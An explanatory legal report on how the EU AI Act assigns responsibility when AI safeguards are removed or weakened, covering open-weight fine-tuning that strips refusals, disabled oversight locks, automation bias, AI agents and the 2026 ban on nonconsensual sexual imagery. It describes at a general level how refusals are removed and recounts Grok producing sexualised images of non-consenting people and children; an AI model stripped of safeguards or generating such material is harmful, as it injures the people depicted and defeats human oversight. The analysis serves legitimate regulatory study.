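# EU rules on AI systems whose safeguards can be removed, and on human oversight

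## How AI safeguards are lost and whom EU law holds responsible

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. A large part of the Act deals with safeguards, meaning any measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm, whether in the model, in the software around it or in the organisation using it. Most safeguards can be removed. A customer or an employee can undo what a developer spent months building, often long after the developer has stopped following the product, and EU law then has to determine who is responsible.

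### Where safeguards sit, and how they go missing

The innermost layer is the model itself. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns, say, the virology that would help someone misuse it. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, mostly by rewarding answers human raters prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to guide, rates both methods as useful but not dependable. Filtering a huge dataset is expensive and error-prone, and determined users keep finding ways past refusals.

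Ordinary software around the model screens what users type and what the model answers, limits what an account may do, and flags abuse. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which explains a new ban on AI-made sexual images of people who never consented, lists safeguards ranging from data cleaning and refusal training to content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, but does not include a human supervisor.

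That supervisor is the outermost layer. Human oversight means supervision by people who can understand, override and stop a system while it is in use. Bengio and colleagues group it with filters and monitors as a control on a running system. For legal purposes it is better to treat it separately, because a developer can supply a filter but someone else has to supply an attentive employee. Oversight does not suit every product. In a chat application with millions of users, for example, no person could read all the answers before they go out.

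Each layer has its typical way of failing. Someone can undo the model's refusals by altering it, usually through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. An operator can switch off a control in the surrounding software, which may take one click and leaves the model unchanged. The supervisor can also drift into accepting whatever the system proposes, which psychologists call automation bias. Unlike the other two failures, this one involves no technical change, since the override button still works but nobody presses it.

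Because single safeguards are weak, developers combine them, so that a filter catches what the model fails to refuse. This helps only as long as one person cannot remove several safeguards at once, which depends a good deal on how the developer released the model.

### Open weights and closed ones

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale from models no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all freely available. In between, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service. Closed models can therefore be altered too, but the developer can monitor the changes and stop them.

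The developer of a closed model can see its traffic, cut off abusive accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. A developer who publishes the model's weights gives up these abilities. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own hardware, remove its refusals, and choose not to install any external filters. Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but they cannot delete the copies people have already saved. The developer can release a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

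Open weights also have benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people without that money build on the result. They can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and they can keep sensitive files on their own machines. Outside researchers can also examine the model for flaws. Regulators cannot dismiss open-weight models as inferior, because in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best of them were less than a year behind the best closed models. Closed models also stay closed only if their developers keep the weights secure. Stolen weights would carry the same dangers as published ones, though no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

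The difference between "open-weight" and "open source" matters legally. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. The AI Act has a narrow exemption for systems under free and open-source licences. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption no longer applies once someone markets the system for a high-risk use, or once the system comes under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

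### A product-safety law for things that keep changing

The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, such as the rules for machinery and lifts. Whoever brings a product to market must first show through a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements, and then put the CE marking on it. National authorities then monitor the market and can step in. Much depends on the product's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, ties to what the provider has put in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

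This works well for a lift, which changes little after inspection, but AI systems change often. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, takes this frequent change as its starting point. The Act deals with change mainly through the concept of substantial modification. This is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change that the provider planned for and assessed in advance is therefore not a substantial modification, however large it is.

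Most duties under the Act fall on providers and deployers. A provider is a company or person that builds an AI system or model, or commissions one, and then supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A company that gives its weights away is therefore still a provider, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that offering a download counts as placing a model on the market. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes private, non-professional use, so someone who strips a model's safeguards at home for their own amusement has no deployer's duties under the Act, though criminal law may still apply.

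A third actor, the downstream modifier, changes a model or system that another party released. Lawyers use the term, but the Act doesn't define it. (The Act does define a "downstream provider", which is a company that builds a model into its own system.) Modifiers have no fixed set of duties, because the Act treats some of them as providers and imposes no duties on others for their changes.

The duties of providers and deployers depend on the category. The highest category is prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and, from December 2026, "nudification" apps. The ban on these apps comes closest to addressing the removal of safeguards directly. Under recital 12, a provider's safeguards must withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and a deployer who circumvents them to make the forbidden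 images also breaks the ban.

High-risk AI systems are subject to the heaviest duties short of a ban. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit. Others are safety components of certain regulated products, or are such products themselves. The duties do not start until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Chatbots and synthetic media fall into a lighter category, which mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output.

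All of those categories concern systems. A model is only part of a system, roughly as an engine is part of a car, and it does nothing for a user until someone adds an interface and a purpose. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different systems, have separate rules. According to Smuha's introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the first draft had no rules for these models, and they were added because of the spread of generative AI. The rules have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

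The most capable models face extra duties because of systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission can also decide to add a model below that threshold.

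### One hiring tool, three ways to lose a safeguard

Suppose a developer, Alder, publishes the weights of a general-purpose model that it has trained to refuse to guess anyone's health or religion. Brindle, a software firm, uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Brindle adds a filter that removes photographs and birth dates, and a lock that holds back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the applicant's file. Corwen, a supermarket chain, buys the tool and assigns a recruiter to check its rankings. Alder is the provider of the model, Brindle is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and Corwen is the deployer of that system.

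If Brindle fine-tunes the model on old hiring decisions before the tool goes on sale and the refusals disappear, Brindle is responsible. It has to show that the finished system complies, and it cannot defend itself by pointing out that Alder's original model behaved better. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify whether Brindle also becomes the provider of a new *model*. Under Commission guidelines, it does if the change used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means over 3 × 10^24 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The amount of computing power used is also a poor indicator of how much safety a modification removes.

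Corwen's own IT department might instead make the change later. If Brindle's assessment did not foresee the change and it affects compliance, it is a substantial modification. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the supermarket then becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system and takes on all of a provider's obligations. Brindle is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It remains unclear how much change counts as substantial. According to CERRE, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, was still working on guidelines on this in June 2026.

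Corwen could end up in the same position without changing any code. If it turns a general chatbot not classified as high-risk into a tool for ranking applicants, it has changed the intended purpose, and Article 25 makes it a provider for that reason alone. It may also get no help from the chatbot company, which doesn't have to give it documentation if the company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

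Suppose a stranger removes the refusals from Alder's model and posts the altered copy online, where Brindle finds it. The stranger probably has no obligations under these provisions, because Article 25 covers people who change *systems* and the stranger changed a model, almost certainly using far less than a third of the original computing power. Responsibility would then fall on Brindle, as the first party in the chain to sell something with a high-risk purpose. If no one like Brindle is involved, the Act may hold no one responsible. Bengio and colleagues list accountability for modified open-weight models among the questions without a clear answer.

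If a Corwen manager disables the lock during the busy season so that rejections go out overnight, responsibility depends largely on what Brindle wrote down beforehand. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must use a high-risk system according to its instructions, so Corwen is in breach if those instructions require the lock. If Brindle's manual presents the lock as an optional setting, Corwen has followed the instructions, and the problem is Brindle's, because it sold a tool that meets the requirements only with the lock on. Providers must also design oversight with reasonably foreseeable misuse in mind, and it is easy to foresee that a manager will disable the lock when work is busy. Disabling the lock might also amount to a substantial modification, which would make Corwen the provider.

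In the final case, the software is unchanged. The recruiter reads files carefully for the first weeks, finds the rankings sensible, and by spring is approving the top five candidates without opening their files. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, Brindle must supply the tool in a form that lets its overseers stay aware of automation bias. Corwen must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must monitor how the system runs. The recruiter, as an employee, has no separate duty under these articles.

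Brindle cannot avoid the high-risk category by arguing that a recruiter reviews the output. The examples in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance treat a CV-ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override it. In another example, on background checks, human review is "formally part of the process" while the output largely decides who advances. Fine-tuning a system or changing its settings happens on a particular day and can move responsibility from one company to another. The Act has no such trigger for a recruiter's gradual loss of attention, which Corwen may notice only by asking why nobody has overridden the tool for months.

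People who want to improve this arrangement disagree about where to act in the chain from Alder to Corwen. Some would rely on the recruiter, giving the person who oversees the system proper training and real authority, which is roughly the Act's present approach for high-risk systems. Others would require developers such as Alder to build safeguards that survive download and fine-tuning. A third group would hold whoever modifies the system responsible, whether that is Brindle, Corwen or the stranger with the altered copy. Still others think the duties are too heavy and arrive too soon, and would lighten and postpone them, which the Digital Omnibus on AI has already partly done.

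## The case for a trained human overseer, as the AI Act makes it

Software safeguards deal with cases that someone anticipated. Brindle, the software firm in the hiring example, filters out photographs and birth dates because its engineers knew that both can lead to discrimination. They may not have anticipated an applicant with a two-year gap because of cancer treatment, or one whose foreign diploma has the same name as a lower qualification. A recruiter who reads those files can notice that a low ranking looks odd, even if no one wrote a rule for such cases, and can call the applicant to ask.

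Article 14 of the AI Act, in the amended text that the European Commission publishes, directs human oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist "despite the application of other requirements". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these other requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply in full whether or not a person oversees the system, so Brindle cannot sell an inaccurate ranking tool on the theory that recruiters will correct it.

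Oversight also helps when someone has removed the other safeguards. Suppose Brindle unknowingly built its tool on the altered copy of Alder's model, and the tool began adding remarks about applicants' religion. The recruiter at Corwen, the supermarket chain, would see the remarks on the screen and could stop using the tool that morning, without having access to the model's weights or knowing the cause. Oversight works less well for faults that a single file does not reveal, such as the tool taking a few points off every applicant from one university.

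The argument also depends on the recruiter forming an opinion independently of the tool. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between people who reach their own view alongside a machine and people whose judgement could not exist without it. Their example of the first group is breast screening, where software flags likely abnormalities and a radiologist weighs the image against the patient's history. A recruiter who opens a file already knowing that the tool ranked it 940th out of 1,000 may be closer to the second group. If so, the check is less useful, because the recruiter and the tool can be wrong for the same reason. The legislators knew that people over-rely on machines and named the problem in Article 14, but only experiments can show how often trained overseers still catch errors.

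### What the provider has to build

Article 14 is a design rule for providers. Its first paragraph requires them to build a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A screen that lists 200 applicants in ranked order above one "approve all" button allows some supervision, but Brindle would struggle to show that it is effective. The second paragraph sets out the aim of oversight, and the third requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

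The third paragraph also divides oversight measures into two types. The provider builds some into the product, where this is technically feasible, and identifies others before sale for the deployer to carry out. Brindle's lock on rejections is built in, while an instruction that a second recruiter should re-read a sample of rejections would be a measure for Corwen. The paragraph allows "either one or both" types, so on a literal reading Brindle could leave everything to Corwen, as long as the measures are suitable for a supermarket to carry out. That would be cheap for Brindle, but the whole safeguard would then depend on written instructions.

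The fourth paragraph says the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do five things. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected results; stay aware of automation bias; interpret the output correctly; decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and intervene or halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

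All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the duty is to *enable* people, so Article 14 does not oblige an overseer to use any of these abilities. The item on automation bias is especially modest because it covers awareness of the bias without specifying whether the bias must be reduced. A warning on the login screen might satisfy a literal reading. A provider who took the problem seriously could hide the tool's ranking until the recruiter has recorded a first impression, or slip in test files with known errors and report how many the recruiter caught.

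The Act requires an AI system to halt in a safe state when someone stops it, as a lift does when it halts at a floor with its doors open. The safe state is harder to define for a ranking tool than for most machinery. If the recruiter stops the tool after it has scored 600 of the day's 1,000 applications, the other 400 should not drop to the bottom of the list or receive automatic rejections. In a safe state, presumably, nothing further goes out and a person can see which files the tool had not reached. Brindle has to work this out beforehand, because a recruiter who presses the button in a hurry is not going to work it out then.

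The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, typically by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A false match can send the police after the wrong person, and a single tired operator could easily miss the error.

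This two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, yet a stadium operator (if other law lets it use such a system at all) could face a stricter rule than a border guard. For police searches of recorded footage, Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, still bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. In a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person, they must also request authorisation from a judge or a suitable administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts. Neither rule requires a second person to check the match.

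Overseers also need to know something about how a system reaches its results. Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer, including the instructions for use and whatever helps people interpret the output. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to work out what these rules require of a hiring tool built on another company's language model. They broke Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One of the questions is what help the overseer gets in interpreting an applicant's score, such as a list of the CV features that counted most or an example of a change that would have altered the result.

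A firm that builds on a closed model may have little to say in reply. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's provider has to give such a firm only high-level documentation, while the detailed specifications go to the AI Office and national authorities. The deployer then lacks information too, and may struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully. Brindle is better off because Alder published its weights. Strangers can use the weights to strip out the model's refusals, but Brindle can also analyse them to give Corwen's recruiter a better explanation of a low score. Punzi and colleagues have not yet measured whether their questions improve oversight, so for now the toolkit mainly shows how much a provider has to find out.

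### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires a deployer's overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but does not define these terms. At Corwen, competence presumably means knowing what a good warehouse manager's CV looks like, and training means learning where this tool tends to go wrong. (The training requirement is separate from the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which the Digital Omnibus on AI weakened.) Authority means that the recruiter can put an applicant back on the shortlist without asking the manager who wants the vacancy filled quickly. Support could include technical help, a colleague to consult and enough time.

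*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, describes firms that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that it is enough. McClune (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, that companies penalise the person who overrides the system. McClune offers little evidence of how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. If Corwen judges its recruiters by the number of vacancies they fill each week, every override slows them down, even if their job description gives them the authority to override.

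The deployer must also take technical and organisational measures to make sure that its staff follow the provider's instructions. It may decide how to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. If Corwen feeds in only applications from its own website and none from the job centre, the recruiter is overseeing a tool that receives only some of the applications.

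Corwen must keep monitoring the tool for as long as it uses it. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. If something looks wrong, a recruiter can use the stop button to halt the tool for an afternoon. The company, which can see the pattern across all 300 shops, decides whether to take the tool out of service in them, so a recruiter's doubts help only if they reach someone who can make that decision.

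Some of this can be checked against the system's automatically generated logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months if they control them and other law does not provide otherwise. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people, in this case the applicants, when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. An applicant who knows that a tool was involved can at least ask for someone to review the decision, and repeated requests may alert Corwen to a fault that no single file reveals.

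### Oversight in the fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also write down their oversight arrangements before they start using a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists. It also requires one from deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment in certain kinds of insurance. The article does not list ordinary private employers. A city council that buys Brindle's tool must therefore do an assessment, but Corwen does not have to, even if their recruiters have the same screen and the same backlog.

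The assessment covers the process in which the deployer will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It must also describe how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use, and what it will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaint channels. Because the council only has to describe its oversight here, an honest account of a poor arrangement would meet this requirement, though it would hardly satisfy Article 26.

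The description is still useful because the council must send its completed form to the market surveillance authority. An official who later receives a complaint can compare what the council promised with the logs. The council must also update the assessment during use if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed. Cutting the number of reviewers from five to one would seem to be such a change, but the wording leaves that judgement to the council.

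The European Commission published a draft of the form on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Its questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft explanatory notice explains which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The duty to do an assessment starts on 2 December 2027, and by then the form should also be available as an automated online tool.

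*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls Article 27 limited in scope and criticises its "minimal procedural safeguards". The criticism of scope is hard to answer for hiring. The Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk because they affect people's access to work, and most of the people they affect are applying to private companies.

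### One recruiter and 1,000 applications

Suppose Corwen receives 1,000 applications a day and assigns one recruiter, working eight hours, to check how the tool ranked them. The recruiter has 28.8 seconds per application, assuming no breaks or other work. In that time they have to open the file, read the CV, look at the reasons for the ranking, form an opinion and record it. Allowing five minutes per application, which is still not long, would take more than 83 hours of work a day, or eleven recruiters.

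As Corwen could point out, many files need only a few seconds, such as an application for a lorry driver's job from someone who has no licence. If 700 of the files took ten seconds each, the other 300, which would need judgement, would still get only about 73 seconds each.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload, so any breach must rest on their general wording. The most direct argument is that Article 26 requires necessary support. A recruiter with 28.8 seconds per file lacks support in any ordinary sense, and their authority to override is of little use if they cannot find the cases that deserve it. On this reading, Corwen is in breach and answers to the market surveillance authority. The reading seems right but remains uncertain, because the duty will not bind employers until December 2027 and so no authority or court has had occasion to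 decide whether "support" includes time.

Brindle's instructions could settle the matter much faster. If they limit each recruiter to 150 files a day, or a little over three minutes per file, Corwen is plainly breaking its duty to follow them. If they require only that a recruiter review every rejection, Corwen will argue that its recruiter does exactly that, and that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. But that freedom exists to let the deployer carry out the provider's oversight measures in its own way, and it does not cover an arrangement that defeats them.

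Brindle may have broken the law as well. It has to supply a tool that people can oversee effectively in the context of its use, and it knows that supermarkets receive thousands of applications. If Brindle claims in its sales brochure that one recruiter can clear 1,000 applications a day, its own design will predictably overload recruiters. Corwen would then be responsible under Article 26 and Brindle under Article 14, and neither firm could use the other's failure as an excuse under those articles. Alder is not involved, because it only published a model.

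If the logs record when the recruiter opened and closed each file, six months of them would show the recruiter's pace and whether the time per file shrank. They might not show whether the recruiter did the reading. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. Those contractors were training a model and were not overseers under the Act, so the parallel is loose. But a recruiter with 28.8 seconds per file has a strong reason to paste the CV into a chatbot, and Corwen's records would then name a person as the overseer when one AI system was checking another.

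Corwen can fix the arrangement by hiring more recruiters or by giving the tool less to do. It might let the tool sort applications by type of job and leave the ranking to people, or have it rank only applicants who meet the formal requirements. Either change would cost money, which Corwen probably bought the tool to save. But a company that keeps only one recruiter on the job has in effect chosen automated rejection, while leaving the recruiter to take the blame for the tool's decisions.

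### The oversight standard

A technical standard could set a caseload limit, or at least a method for working one out. CEN and CENELEC, two official European standards organisations, are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists one of these "harmonised" standards in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to show for themselves that their systems meet those requirements.

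The standard on human oversight has changed its number. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, described it as EN 18229-1, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft published under that number in May 2026, covers only logging. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's catalogue entry, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry in Germany.

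The table of contents that DIN has published suggests a more demanding text than Article 14. It lists clauses on the time available for a reaction, on "overload and conflict", and on the review of oversight assignments. It also lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Further clauses set conditions for measures that a provider leaves to the deployer and limit the risk that remains then, which could stop Brindle from handing the whole job to Corwen. For remote biometric identification, the clauses cover technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and keeping the reviewers independent of one another.

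If the final version includes the overload clause with a usable test, Corwen's recruiter could benefit indirectly. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which here means Brindle rather than Corwen. But a provider that had tested how many files a person can review properly would have good reason to put the figure in its instructions for use, and Article 26 would then bind Corwen to it. A standard for providers can therefore limit a deployer's staffing cuts, as long as the provider is willing to tell its customers that the tool needs more people than they hoped.

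Work on the standards has run late, and the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission now checks each draft it has requested before the public enquiry. According to ETUC, since October 2025 a draft can be published straight after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. Skipping that vote saves months, but it gives unions and consumer groups, who often hear of problems late, one less chance to object. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards organisations work. DIN sells the full oversight draft for €105.20 and up.

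One harmonised standard for the Act already exists. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the listing of EN 18286:2026 on 19 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures, and does not specify what a recruiter's screen should look like. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which does deal with oversight, but as guidance.

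Commission guidance has so far been most useful on preliminary questions, such as whether a CV-ranking tool counts as high-risk and who must write an impact assessment. McClune complains that nobody says how to meet the oversight requirement or who the overseer should be. That complaint is becoming less true for providers as the draft standard advances, but it is still fair for an employer such as Corwen, which has to decide how many people to assign to oversight.

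### Agents that do not wait for approval

The hiring tool so far produces a list and waits. An AI agent uses other software to carry out a series of steps towards a goal, without stopping for approval at each one. Article 14 has no separate rule for agents and applies to them only if they are high-risk systems. It generally doesn't cover an agent that books business trips, but it would cover Brindle's tool if Brindle turned it into an agent that reads applications, checks references, ranks people, writes to them and books interviews.

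A recruiter could not approve every step. At twelve steps per application, 1,000 applications a day would require 12,000 approvals, or one every 2.4 seconds over an eight-hour day. If such agents are to be lawful, the duty must mean something else. Baum and Laux make a helpful distinction between two roles. A gate is a person without whom the process produces no decision, and a switch is a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise run by itself. Brindle's lock makes the recruiter a gate. When a manager disables the lock, the recruiter becomes a switch, even if nothing else about the job changes.

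Article 14 mostly requires that a person be able to intervene in an AI system. A recruiter can understand, disregard, override and stop a system that runs without waiting for approval, so an agent does not break the article merely by acting first. The two-person check on biometric matches is stricter, because the deployer may take no action until both people have confirmed the match. Data protection law and the rules on platform work have their own tests for when a person's involvement counts. According to Baum and Laux, the power to intervene is not enough under the AI Act, since the person must also be prepared and able to use it effectively.

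Intervening is the hard part of overseeing a fast agent, and much depends on when the person acts. A recruiter who watches live can stop a rejection before it goes out, if the agent is slow enough to follow. A recruiter who reads the log the next day can change the settings for future applications, but the letters have already gone out. A recruiter can also set limits before the agent starts, such as letting it book interviews but never send a rejection, or requiring it to hand over any file that mentions an illness. Baum and Laux compare this with a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person can still adjust how sensitive it is. They expect such limits to remain workable for agents whose speed, opacity and scale make live monitoring and later review unworkable, provided that someone keeps inspecting what the agent does and revising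 the limits, because a setting that nobody can revisit is just part of the design.

Limits set in advance would probably not satisfy Article 14 on their own, however well chosen, because it requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use and can interrupt it. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room, but it would be hard to argue that it removes the stop function for the systems that act most freely. A cautious provider would set limits in advance, require human approval before steps that nobody can undo, such as a rejection, and let the agent do the rest freely. The recruiter's time would still be a problem, though a smaller one, since approving 900 rejections a day leaves only 32 seconds for each.

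The stop button also becomes harder to design. When a recruiter halts an agent halfway through its work, some applicants have interview slots, others have heard nothing, and another program may still be waiting to send messages on the agent's instructions. Stopping only the model would leave that program running. To reach a safe state, the agent needs a record of the actions it has started and some way to reverse them.

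The draft oversight standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Its headings for types of oversight measure are retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None is specifically about limits set in advance. More specific advice may take a while. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, met on 16 November 2026 and discussed whether to advise on AI agents or AI companions.

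## The case for making developers build safeguards that resist removal

The recruiter at Corwen can stop only the copy of the tool that Corwen uses. If a stranger removes the refusals from Alder's model and posts the result online, anyone can download it, and many will use it without supervision. Because each company's oversight covers only its own use of a tool, some people want the law to act earlier, by regulating the developer.

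The person who removes a model's safeguards is also hard to regulate, because they may be anonymous, live outside the EU, or be a private user with no duties under the Act. But regulators can identify and locate Alder. It knows how it trained the model, can test how easily others could remove its refusals, and decides whether to publish the weights. Before release it holds the only copy, so an improvement made then protects everyone, which no later fix can do. If the law is to require safeguards that resist removal, it has to require them from Alder before release.

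This argument is stronger on who can act than on whether acting will work. It is not settled how far any safeguard can survive deliberate retraining, and a duty that nobody can meet would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Such a duty may also be unfair, because someone who spends a week removing a safeguard seems more to blame than the firm that built it. EU law now addresses the question for one kind of harm, sexual images of children and of people who did not consent to them, by making a developer's liability depend partly on how much work it takes to get past the safeguards.

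### From Grok to a ban

Small websites offered "nudification" for years before the EU acted. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a typical site, where the first few pictures are free and customers need only an email address and an ordinary portrait of someone, who is not asked for consent. The sites caused repeated scandals, including an outcry in Spain over faked nude pictures of girls, but the problem remained confined to obscure companies.

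In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had it make large numbers of sexualised images of people who had not consented, some of them children. Köver thinks that this drew more public attention than any of the small providers had. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports that 61 authorities around the world issued a joint statement, coordinated through the Global Privacy Assembly. They were particularly concerned about image generators built into widely used social media platforms.

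The Grok scandal partly supports the case for a duty on developers, because a human overseer could not have checked every picture in advance and only the company running the chatbot could stop it for all users at once. But Grok was a hosted service, and users could simply type requests without downloading or retraining a model. The scandal showed what happens when safeguards are too weak, which is an easier problem for a developer to solve than safeguards that someone else removes.

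The EU was already revising the AI Act at the time, mainly to simplify it and postpone deadlines. Members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban, and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, included one in their proposals. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban, arguing that the Digital Services Act mainly addresses how such pictures spread on platforms and that national laws on digital sexualised violence vary widely. A ban in the AI Act would reach the companies that supply the tools.

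The Council approved the final text on 29 June 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The bans took effect on 2 December, less than a year after the Grok scandal and a year before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools.

Article 5(1) has two new prohibitions. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons, people who do not exist, or partial nudity where the intimate parts stay covered. A tool that only edits pictures of a colleague to show them in underwear is therefore outside the ban, even if the pictures are humiliating.

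Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent. The only exception is for people with a "without right" defence under national law. According to recital 13 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, this includes police work and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to test it). Developers need the exception because they cannot find out whether a filter works without trying to get past it. But the defence depends on national law, so a test that is lawful in one member state might be unlawful in another.

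The bans also cover use, but only where a deployer uses a system to make the forbidden material. They do not cover making it by accident or using a badly protected tool for something lawful. Private use is still left to the criminal law, so in practice the new bans apply mainly to whoever supplies the tool.

### The test for providers

Article 5(1a) sets out two ways a provider can break either ban. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. A site that advertises undressed pictures of anyone's classmates breaks the law on that ground, whatever filters it has.

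An app for making nude pictures of consenting adults can be lawful, but under recital 12 it should have a way to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A checkbox for the customer to confirm that consent would hardly be reliable, since the customer has a reason to lie.

The second way concerns general tools, such as photo editors and chatbots, and has three conditions, all of which must be met. The forbidden material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or capabilities. People must be able to produce it without "significant technical modification". And the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

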